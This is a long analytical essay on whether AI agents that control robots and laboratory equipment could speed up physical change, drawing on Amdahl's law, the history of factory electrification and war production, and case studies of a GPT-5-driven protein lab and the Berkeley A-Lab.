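# AI agents that act on the physical world: how robots, automated laboratories and infrastructure could change the pace of history

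## What the argument claims and how to measure it

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and permissions so that its outputs cause actions and not only text. Most agents work inside computers, where they write programs, search files and fill in forms, but researchers and companies have begun to connect some to laboratory instruments, robots, vehicles and power systems. Several writers on AI have argued that these agents could change how fast history moves. On their view, the pace of a civilisation's change should be judged by how fast intelligence turns ideas into physical effects, whereas for most of the modern period people judged it by how fast ideas spread.

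An agent acts on the physical world through actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into physical change, such as motors, valves, robot arms and pumps. If it also has a sensor to measure what happened, the agent can run a closed loop, in which the results of one action or experiment decide the next without a person choosing it. A thermostat is a very simple closed loop. A more ambitious one is a laboratory in which software reads a measurement, picks the next mixture and has a machine prepare it. If a scientist looks at each result and picks the next mixture herself, the loop is open, even if robots do all the pipetting.

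Physical actions differ from digital ones in ways that affect speed. They take time that thinking harder can't shorten, such as the time a bacterial culture needs to grow. They also use up material, so each attempt costs money. Many are irreversible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but nobody can recover a reagent that went into the wrong vessel. Robots also take longer to copy than software. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, notes that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, whereas manufacturers with a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to produce millions. Software agents owe much of their success to cheap trial and error, and an agent in charge of a furnace can do far less of it.

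### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Printing, the telegraph and the internet changed how fast ideas travel and who controls them.
2. People still had to turn the ideas into things.
3. AI agents with access to equipment could do that part too.
4. Therefore the pace of change would come to depend on physical execution.

The history of printing supports the opening premise well. According to *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, every major European city had its own printers within half a century of Gutenberg's first press, and by then they had produced more books than scribes had in the previous thousand years. Printing also shifted control. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval, but he had no means of governing presses scattered across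 a continent. The telegraph later cut the time news took to cross an ocean from a week or more by ship to minutes, and it put the owners of the wires between sender and reader. The internet made copying a text almost free and gave much of the control to the companies that run the platforms.

These inventions carried messages, but people had to build whatever the messages described, and that limited how fast the physical world changed. Engineers could read about the electric motor long before most factories ran on one. The spread of ideas still mattered to physical history, and Brookings counts the Reformation and the scientific method among the effects of the printing press.

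The conclusion does not follow as stated, though, because the fact that agents can build things doesn't show that building sets the pace of change. The argument also needs the premise that thinking becomes so fast and cheap that people no longer wait for it. With that premise, the one about agents and equipment is unnecessary. If thinking were instant and agents had no access to any machine, the pace of change would depend on physical execution more than ever. Access to equipment matters because it could raise that pace. "Depends on physical execution" can therefore mean that physical work holds everything else back or that physical work is about to speed up, and people who make the argument tend to shift from one meaning to the other.

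The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours presents the two meanings as successive stages in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. In this scenario, digital scientists advance quickly in mathematics and philosophy, which need no apparatus, but are soon held back in other fields because they cannot handle physical objects. Robotics then becomes the most profitable activity in the world. Without robots, extra intelligence eventually loses its value, perhaps because everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. 80,000 Hours also concedes that robots may remain unable, or may not have permission, to do enough of the work for a physical acceleration to start.

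### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of such agents often conflate three claims, even though each can be true while the next is false: that agents can act physically, that this shortens the lead time from idea to effect, and that society as a whole changes faster.

A demonstration is enough to show that agents can act physically. Someone connects an agent to a machine, checks that the machine does the job, and records how often a person had to step in.

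Lead time, the calendar time between having a workable idea and that idea changing the physical world at scale, is harder to establish. The evidence has to compare lead times with and without the agent. An agent may run a pump all night without shortening the lead time, because the team then waits three months for a permit. Most demonstrations report speed at a single task, which is weak evidence about lead time.

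The claim about society is the largest and also the vaguest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought publication, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment that squeezes everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought, learning and negotiation do not speed up with the technology, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so the scenario differs from one in which everything runs ten times faster and the same events simply arrive sooner. It is closer to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

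If that is right, "society changes faster" covers several rates that can change by different amounts. New weapons and medicines might arrive at ten times the old rate while elections, court cases and childhoods take as long as before. Anyone who makes the claim should say which rates they mean. The mismatch also matters because people who have less time to decide may decide differently. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 negotiations, believed that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led to a far riskier course.

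### Dividing up the lead time

The lead time from idea to effect has five stages, and AI does not affect them all equally. The stages are working out what to make and how, building it and any apparatus it needs, testing it, correcting the design based on the tests, and deploying it at scale. Deployment includes approval, manufacture in quantity and delivery.

Medicine shows how much time the last of these stages can take. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel's early 2026 interview with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei similarly divided the work of delivering a cure into steps: discovering the treatment, manufacturing it, getting it through the regulators and getting it to everyone. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to go through all of them. Polio vaccines have existed for decades, but health workers are still trying to reach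 the last places where the disease survives.

A short formula gives the effect of speeding up one part:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the accelerated part, s is the factor by which that part speeds up, and S is the speed-up of the whole process. If the original duration is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s. S is the original duration divided by the sum of these two times. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its upper bound, 1/(1 − p).

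Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the gain from adding processors. Amodei invoked the law in the same interview, and his figures illustrate it. Patel had pressed him on the gap between lines of code written and work finished. Amodei said AI was by then writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

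In an invented example, a ten-year project spends three years on thinking, two on building, two on testing, one on correcting and two on deploying. In the table, everything after the thinking counts as physical work.

| What changes | Time the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking becomes instant | 7 years | 1.43 times |
| Physical work goes five times faster, thinking stays the same | 4.4 years | 2.3 times |
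| Thinking becomes instant and physical work goes five times faster | 1.4 years | 7.1 times |
| The same, except that deployment still takes two years | 3 years | 3.3 times |

Instant thinking, the most that an AI model confined to a screen could offer, saves three years out of ten. Making the physical work five times faster saves more than that, but only the two together give the sevenfold gain. In the bottom row, a single stage that doesn't speed up removes more than half of that gain. The formula also gives the physical speedup needed to reach a target. For the project to go ten times faster with instant thinking, the seven years of physical work would have to be done in one.

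This arithmetic takes the list of steps as given, but a better thinker may need fewer of them. A chemist who finds the right compound on the third attempt instead of the thirtieth spends less time testing, even though each test takes just as long. The arithmetic also covers only one project. A hundred laboratories working side by side can multiply a field's output without shortening any single project. Reports that a field has sped up tenfold and that its projects take nearly as long as before may therefore both be accurate.

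### What intelligence cannot hurry

How large p and s are depends on what intelligence can and cannot accelerate. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) lists the obstacles. He assumes an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He then applies an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, so he asks what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful.

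The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to make, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have more theories than their accelerators can decide between, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem. Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors compound, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. Human constraints include laws, trial requirements and people's unwillingness to change their habits. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but spread less than they might have. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, a stirred pudding can't be unstirred, and computation needs a minimum of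 energy for each bit it erases.

In his account, physical law is the only absolute constraint. The other factors heavily limit what intelligence can do at first, but over time intelligence makes it possible to work around them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish or by designing an instrument to collect the missing data. Such an instrument must then be built, which brings back the physical delay at another stage.

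He applied the list to biology and guessed that powerful AI would deliver the next 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years. He reasoned that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that cleverness limits those discoveries more than laboratory time does. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. This case gives his argument some support because it shows that good ideas lie unused, but it doesn't show how much laboratory time people would spend on all the unused ideas that turn out to be bad.

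Amodei was firmer about the upper limit. He was very sceptical that a century of progress in biology could fit into one year, because experiments and hardware work take some minimum time and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times. Yet he was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since many experiments can run in parallel. This is again the difference between one project and a whole field, and it explains how he can forecast so much progress while being so cautious about each experiment.

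Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives less weight to physical obstacles. It accepts that experiments, equipment and manual work will hold research back, but still considers a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not. One reason is that progress is an average across fields, so advances in mathematics and computer science can make up for a standstill in medicine. Another is that scarce experiments would become far more productive if researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought designing them. To allow for physical constraints, the paper raises its estimate of the necessary increase in research effort from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold.

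The appeal to averages does not help much here, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not supply a century's worth of power stations. The factor of ten is also an assumption, and its form matters more than its size. It implies that more thinking can make up for physical delay, whereas in the speed-up formula the delay sets a minimum time that no amount of thinking can reduce. Which is right depends on how far thought can replace physical steps, through simulation, the reuse of old data or better-chosen tests. That surely varies from field to field, since simulation can replace some toxicity tests but not the construction of a bridge.

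Amodei's writing since 2024 keeps the same framework but changes the emphasis. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he thought physical work would protect human jobs for some time but not long, since powerful AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them. He suggested to Patel adding a year or two for robotics, and described the spread of AI through the economy as "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast", because firms have to get new tools past their lawyers and security staff and then retrain their people. Patel objected that an AI worker can read a company's entire files in minutes and that companies take on slow, unpredictable humans all the time, so talk of slow adoption may be an excuse for what the models cannot yet do. His objection is stronger for office work than for factory work, where the AI needs a machine that someone must first build, install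 and certify.

By June the emphasis had shifted to human constraints. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and predicted that a surge of AI-designed candidates would overwhelm it. He wanted regulators to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept simulation in place of some slow experiments, including toxicology tests on several animal species.

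In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. It still gave 5–10 years for curing most major diseases, the same range Amodei had given for biology two years earlier. This is roughly what his list of limits would predict, since faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. The essay also concluded that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. The human constraints Amodei described in 2024 mostly slowed the use of what intelligence discovers, whereas the proposed law would slow the growth of the intelligence itself.

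## How long ideas took to change industry before AI: electric motors and war production

If the spread of ideas had set the pace of physical change, industry should have changed much faster after the telegraph. Economic historians' estimates of how fast news travelled and how long inventions took to come into use allow a rough check.

### The speed of news

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark listed how long news of distant events took to reach London. According to his table, reproduced in *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009), news of the Battle of the Nile in 1798 took 62 days to travel 2,073 miles, or 1.4 miles an hour. This fits The Independent's account that the sloop carrying Nelson's report reached Portsmouth two months after the battle. News of Trafalgar in 1805 travelled at 2.7 miles an hour. In 1891, a report of the Nobi earthquake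 in Japan travelled 5,916 miles in a day, or 246 miles an hour. Clark counted in whole days, so the earthquake report may have travelled much faster.

Most of the acceleration in the speed of news came late. *Technological Progress Measured in the Speed of Information*, a page on the learning site 1cademy, reports that news of the Indian mutiny of 1857 took 46 days to arrive, while news of Lincoln's assassination in 1865 took 13. The speed of news rose about ninetyfold between Trafalgar and the Nobi earthquake. Measured from the Battle of the Nile, the increase was nearly twice that.

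Clark's figures for the speed of news probably overstate how much faster useful ideas spread. A manufacturer could learn from a telegram that a new machine existed, but hardly how to build or run it.

### How long inventions took to arrive

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place the adoption lag. Records rarely show when a country began to use something, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the date from the way use grew afterwards. In their model a technology is a stream of ever better versions. The first few that a country takes up add a great deal to the range it has, and later ones add proportionally less, so use climbs steeply at first and then flattens. With the terms for income and wages left out, the equation is:

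m(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

Here m is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, such as tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, and T is the year of adoption. The constant a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, while b and c are the same for every country. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate, which comes to c/10 ten years after adoption and c/50 after fifty. So the more sharply a country's growth is slowing, the more recently it must have adopted the technology. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and then found a and T for each of the other countries. The lag is T minus the year of invention.

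Steam and motor ships are dated from 1788, and the method puts their adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These are the dates that best fit the curves, so a steamer may well have docked in Lagos long before 1959.

Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption averaged 47 years, with a median of 35. The version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published two years later put the average at 45. The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 101 for passenger railways, 57 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. These estimates are rough. Nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs had estimated adoption dates more than a decade before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

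If a technology was invented ten years later, its lag in reaching the average country was 4.3 years shorter. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), which covers a larger set of 31 technologies, found that lags fell by about 67% for each century of later invention. That is a threefold improvement, compared with ninetyfold or more for news. The telegraph took an average of 56 years to reach a country. Even if faster communication caused the whole threefold fall, the speed-up formula implies that slow communication accounted for at most about two thirds of the original lag. Its share was probably much smaller, because lags kept falling at nearly the same rate after 1950, when news could get little faster.

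The very short recent lags should also be read with caution. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they used only series with more than ten yearly observations, which excluded any country that adopted the internet after the early 1990s. Because they date the internet from 1983, no lag they measured for it could be much longer than ten years. Lags also depend on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 2 years for 4G mobile networks and 56 for solar power, but they count 4G from its commercial launch and solar power from a cell at Bell Labs in 1954. The contrast between fast digital and slow physical technologies is probably real, but smaller than the gap between those two numbers.

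A technology is also far from widespread use when it first arrives in a country. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich countries, while the gap in how widely people used the technologies had grown. The time from idea to effect is therefore longer than the adoption lag.

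### One motor per machine

Averages like these don't show what happened in that time, but the electrification of American factories is a good case for finding out. The economist Paul David made it famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which compared the slow gains from electric power with those from computers. Devine (1983) had already reconstructed the engineering in *From Shafts to Wires*.

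In a typical steam-powered factory, one central engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned from morning to night no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Early users generally replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

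Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A manager could now shut down one department while another worked late, and factories typically used 20–25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

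Unit drive put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. But managers could place machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could run where belts had hung. Operators could also keep a machine at a steady speed or change its speed without leaving the work to shift a belt. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same machinery, floor space and workers. These were enthusiasts' estimates, but they explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power.

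Devine's figures show how long the gains took to reach manufacturing as a whole:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of the capacity used to drive machinery grew from less than 5% to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise.

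David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories built for steam or water power, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Owners often just added motors to them, which saved coal but left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came with new buildings, ideally on one storey, where materials could move in a line from one machine to the next. These buildings could also be lighter and cheaper, since their walls and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting.

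The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. The supply of electricity was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the power for their motors themselves, which many small firms could not do. Cheap power from large utilities became the main supply only during the following decade.

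The skills needed to use electric motors well spread more slowly than the wiring. A motor did not raise output unless someone reorganised the work around it. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and gave them free engineering help. Experts disagreed for decades about the best arrangement. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive, in which one motor powers several machines through a shaft, for many purposes. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

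David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests shared causes. They identify two, electrification and more expensive labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a long gap between invention and faster productivity growth for steam and computing as well as electricity.

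In 1895, some engineers were already arguing that every tool should have its own motor. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the most common only in the late 1910s and 1920s, roughly 25 years later. The idea itself could have spread much faster, since a telegram could cross the country in minutes.

### War production, 1940–1945

American war production shows that industry can change quickly, even though electrification was slow. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, when a much larger share were heavy bombers.

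Shipyards achieved something similar with the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel that American designers adapted from a British one and fitted with an old-fashioned type of steam engine. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. Within two years the average was around six weeks, and by the end of the war the yards had built about 2,700. In November 1942 one yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but this was a publicity feat that depended on weeks of preparation. Ordinary build times also slightly overstate the yards' speed, because they no longer included the time workers spent welding large sections together away from the slipway before lifting them into place. Many of the hastily welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

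The most important difference from peacetime was probably that the government gave military production priority. It stopped the manufacture of civilian cars in February 1942 and rationed steel, copper and aluminium in favour of military orders. It also paid for most of the new plant and guaranteed to buy the output, which removed the risk that had made peacetime owners keep old factories. Labour was available because the Depression had not quite ended. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to little more than 1% in 1944, and millions of women took industrial jobs. Officials also signed contracts without competitive bidding and postponed antitrust cases that might have disrupted production. Ideas about production helped too, but better ship and aircraft designs can't explain much of the change, because the designs were mostly familiar.

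Earlier electrification probably helped too. Devine notes that unit drive let managers move machines and extend a building without redesigning a system of shafts. A car plant switching to aircraft parts had to make these kinds of changes.

Some of the delay remained even with a known product and almost unlimited money. Ford took about three years to get from an empty field to full production of the B-24 bomber, which had first flown in December 1939. The company broke ground for an enormous factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941, finished its first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942, and reached a rate of about one an hour only in 1944. Its engineers had to make thousands of special tools for a design that the Army kept changing, and it struggled to find and house enough workers.

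War production and electrification are not fully comparable. The government was a single customer that wanted enormous numbers of a few products, whereas thousands of factory owners each had to decide whether electric motors were worth the trouble. The war effort also took roughly two fifths of national output at its peak, which no country would spend to speed up every new technology.

### Were ideas and institutions the real constraint?

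A critic could accept all of this and still argue that factories changed slowly for reasons other than the physical work itself. People may not yet have understood how motors could be useful, or laws and markets may have given them no reason to act.

Limited understanding of what electricity could do in a factory explains perhaps a dozen years of the delay in adopting it. According to Devine, most manufacturers before the 1890s saw electricity as a good way to carry power to a factory, and engineers began to discuss it widely as a means of raising production only from about 1895. Limited understanding doesn't explain the next 25 years, when the idea was in the engineering journals but most factories still lacked the buildings and machine tools to use it. The two causes overlap, however, because manufacturers learned much about good layouts only by building them.

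The case for institutions is stronger. In an earlier study of many countries, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on education and skills, the type of government, openness to trade and whether the country had already adopted the preceding technology. Japan, for example, adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but after the political revolution of 1867–68 it adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as fast as other industrial countries. In the United States, David and Wright attribute cheap electricity partly to political changes that let utilities largely escape regulation by town governments. War production also supports the case for institutions, since money and permission changed far more between 1940 and 1944 than engineering did.

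Yet institutions can't be the whole explanation. In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries for 18%. These figures may understate the role of institutions, because a habit or rule that all countries share would not appear as a difference between them. Still, the same country adopted some technologies decades faster than others under the same laws. And Willow Run took years to reach full production even after the government had removed most of the usual obstacles.

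The historical half of the argument therefore needs correcting, because physical execution was already the slow step long before AI and remained slow after news became almost instantaneous. The supposed shift of the slow step from spreading ideas to carrying them out may be a change in what people pay attention to as much as a change in the world. Execution was slow partly because replacing things that still worked cost too much. A factory owner in 1905 could read about unit drive and buy the motors, but still had no good reason to pull down a profitable building. AI agents that only designed the new factory faster would have done little to change that decision, but machines that made construction far cheaper might have changed it.

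## Two automated laboratories: protein production and new materials

Laboratories are a natural place to look for AI agents that shorten physical work, because computers already control many of their instruments and changing an experiment costs far less than rebuilding a factory. Two laboratories, one that makes proteins in Boston and one that bakes inorganic powders in Berkeley, have published enough detail to show how time is spent when software decides what to do next.

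Both are self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The one in Boston is also a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by sending instructions. A cloud laboratory is not self-driving if its customers choose every experiment. In either kind, engineers first have to break each procedure into steps that machines can repeat with standard-size containers, because a robot arm usually can't cope with an odd-shaped flask or a sticky lid the way a technician can.

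### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Biologists usually make proteins inside living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. The method is quick but expensive. The ingredients also affect one another, so finding a better recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

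In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and connected the model to the cloud laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to make a standard test protein as cheaply as possible per gram. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure a mixture's brightness to tell how much protein it has produced.

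GPT-5 begins each round by writing a file that describes a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. A plate holds 78 different mixtures, each in four wells to show how much results vary, plus controls and samples of known concentration. Software then checks the design against a set of formal rules, called a schema, and rejects any plate that the laboratory could not make, for instance because a chemical is out of stock or the dispensers can't handle the volumes. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

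Ginkgo's software turns the surviving designs into instructions for its robots. Each robot is a cart with one instrument, such as a dispenser or an incubator, and a jointed arm that passes plates to and from a track linking the carts. One dispenser uses sound to propel tiny droplets into the wells, and others add the DNA and the cell extract. The plates then sit at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, before a plate reader measures their glow. The data go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

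The team went through six such steps in six months:

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | Main changes people made beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | None (they adjusted the chemical stocks during the step) |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | None reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | New chemicals from GPT-5's list of requests |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract; web access, analysis software and more data for GPT-5 |
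| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | None reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring GPT-5's designs |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, which Olsen and colleagues at Northwestern University published in August 2025, was $698. The yield was also 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

Accounts of the experiment differ on its size. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) and the closing discussion by Smith and colleagues both give more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, but the main results by Smith and colleagues give 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The plates in the table add up to 480, so the smaller count is the right one for the six steps. The other 100 plates were probably trial runs and repeats, though neither account explains the gap. The mixtures in the individual steps add up to 28,008, which is also less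 than the 29,527 reported.

### Five days of incubation in six months

If all the plates in a step incubated together, six steps of 20 hours would take five days, less than 3% of the six months. Even if the protein had formed instantly, the project would therefore have been only slightly shorter.

Five days is a theoretical minimum, because dispensers fill plates one after another and step 0 alone had 146 plates. But the incubators were hardly the constraint. At 20 hours each, the 480 plates needed 9,600 hours of incubation, so over six months an average of just over two plates were incubating at any moment. Ginkgo's robots also had other work, and when the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because no machine was free to process them.

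Smith and colleagues give no timetable, so the rest of the delay can only be inferred from the work they describe. In step 0, wells containing the same mixture often gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some stocks so that the acoustic dispenser could measure them out more accurately, replaced an ingredient that was settling out of solution, and tested the changes by hand. Typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5's notebooks then included requests for so many new chemicals that the team had the model rank them before ordering those that were commercially available.

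Between steps 2 and 3, people also switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the cell extract. To make the extract, they grow bacteria overnight, move them to a fermenter, wash and freeze the cells, then thaw them, crush them under pressure and spin out the debris. An outside company grew the DNA in bulk. Any of these jobs could easily take longer than a 20-hour incubation, especially if it meant waiting for a delivery.

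The work sped up once they were done. Steps 3 to 5 took two months and used 238 plates, about as many as the first three steps had used in four months. Most of the earlier delay therefore probably came from preparing materials, fixing equipment and waiting for a turn, rather than from the fixed pace of biology, which is the first limit on Amodei's list. Better automation could shorten all three. This is encouraging for anyone who expects agents to speed up physical research, but it also means that a faster model would not have helped much.

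### How much of the gain was the model's?

People in this laboratory still prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the plates, and wrote all the protocols that the robots followed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard as a driver layer for connecting agents to different devices. The standard is an attempt to have agents do more of this connecting work.

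Only two of the 480 GPT-5 plate designs that reached the robots had fundamental flaws. In one, the model changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so they made no protein. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent the first error from recurring.

It is harder to say how much of the 40% saving is due to GPT-5. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. Olsen's recipe cost $1,676 a litre. The new one cost $422 a gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre cost about $1,283. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield therefore contributed about equally to the saving.

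GPT-5 contributed little to the lower cost per litre. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe. The new mixtures use less of both, with extract at 25% of the volume instead of 30%, and DNA at 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. The robots put the same dose of each into every well, so GPT-5 did not choose these amounts. Based on the published costs, the smaller doses account for roughly five sixths of the saving per litre, and cheaper chemicals account for the rest.

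GPT-5 deserves more credit for the higher yield, since it chose the other ingredients and found mixtures that made more protein from less extract. But the improved extract and DNA probably helped too. Smith and colleagues compared their yield with the one Olsen's team had reported using its own materials. Testing Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's extract and DNA would show more clearly how much GPT-5's recipe contributed.

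Performance jumped most at step 3, when GPT-5 also received Olsen's paper and could start from the best published recipe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that so many changes at once make the gains hard to attribute. There is some evidence that the model understood the problem before then, because it had already requested several of the ingredients that turned out to be crucial to Olsen's recipe. Results also improved in step 4, when people reported no major changes, which is probably the clearest sign that the loop itself was working.

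Still, an ordinary optimisation program might have done as well with the same robots. Researchers have used machine learning on cell-free mixtures for years, and Smith and colleagues do not report testing such a program for comparison. They believe the work would have been impossible at that scale and speed without an AI-driven laboratory, but the robots explain much of the speed, and people could have used them with other software.

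The record also depended on a final step outside the automated loop, in which staff measured the winning yield by hand in small tubes. More oxygen reaches the mixture in tubes than in the 384-well plates that the robots used. In those plates, the same recipe gave 0.29 grams per litre, barely above the estimated 0.25 for Olsen's. Another of GPT-5's recipes gave 0.72 in the plates, although its results varied widely. In tubes, it cost $430 a gram, only slightly more than the record recipe.

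All of this concerned one protein. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve others, a standard laboratory test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI lists the reliance on a single protein as a limitation and notes that a model able to improve laboratory protocols has implications for biosecurity. The experiment shows convincingly that an agent can run a long series of physical experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about lead time, because no comparable team did the same project without GPT-5 and no manufacturer has yet used the recipe at scale.

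### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The Boston laboratory could easily measure its results because its protein glowed. A laboratory that makes new solids has no such signal, and this caused considerable trouble early in the A-Lab's history. The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58.

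*Nature* later corrected *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), and the corrected version describes how the team chose its targets. They searched the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures, for compounds that existed only as calculations but should be stable. They dropped those with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and those likely to react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose targets whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

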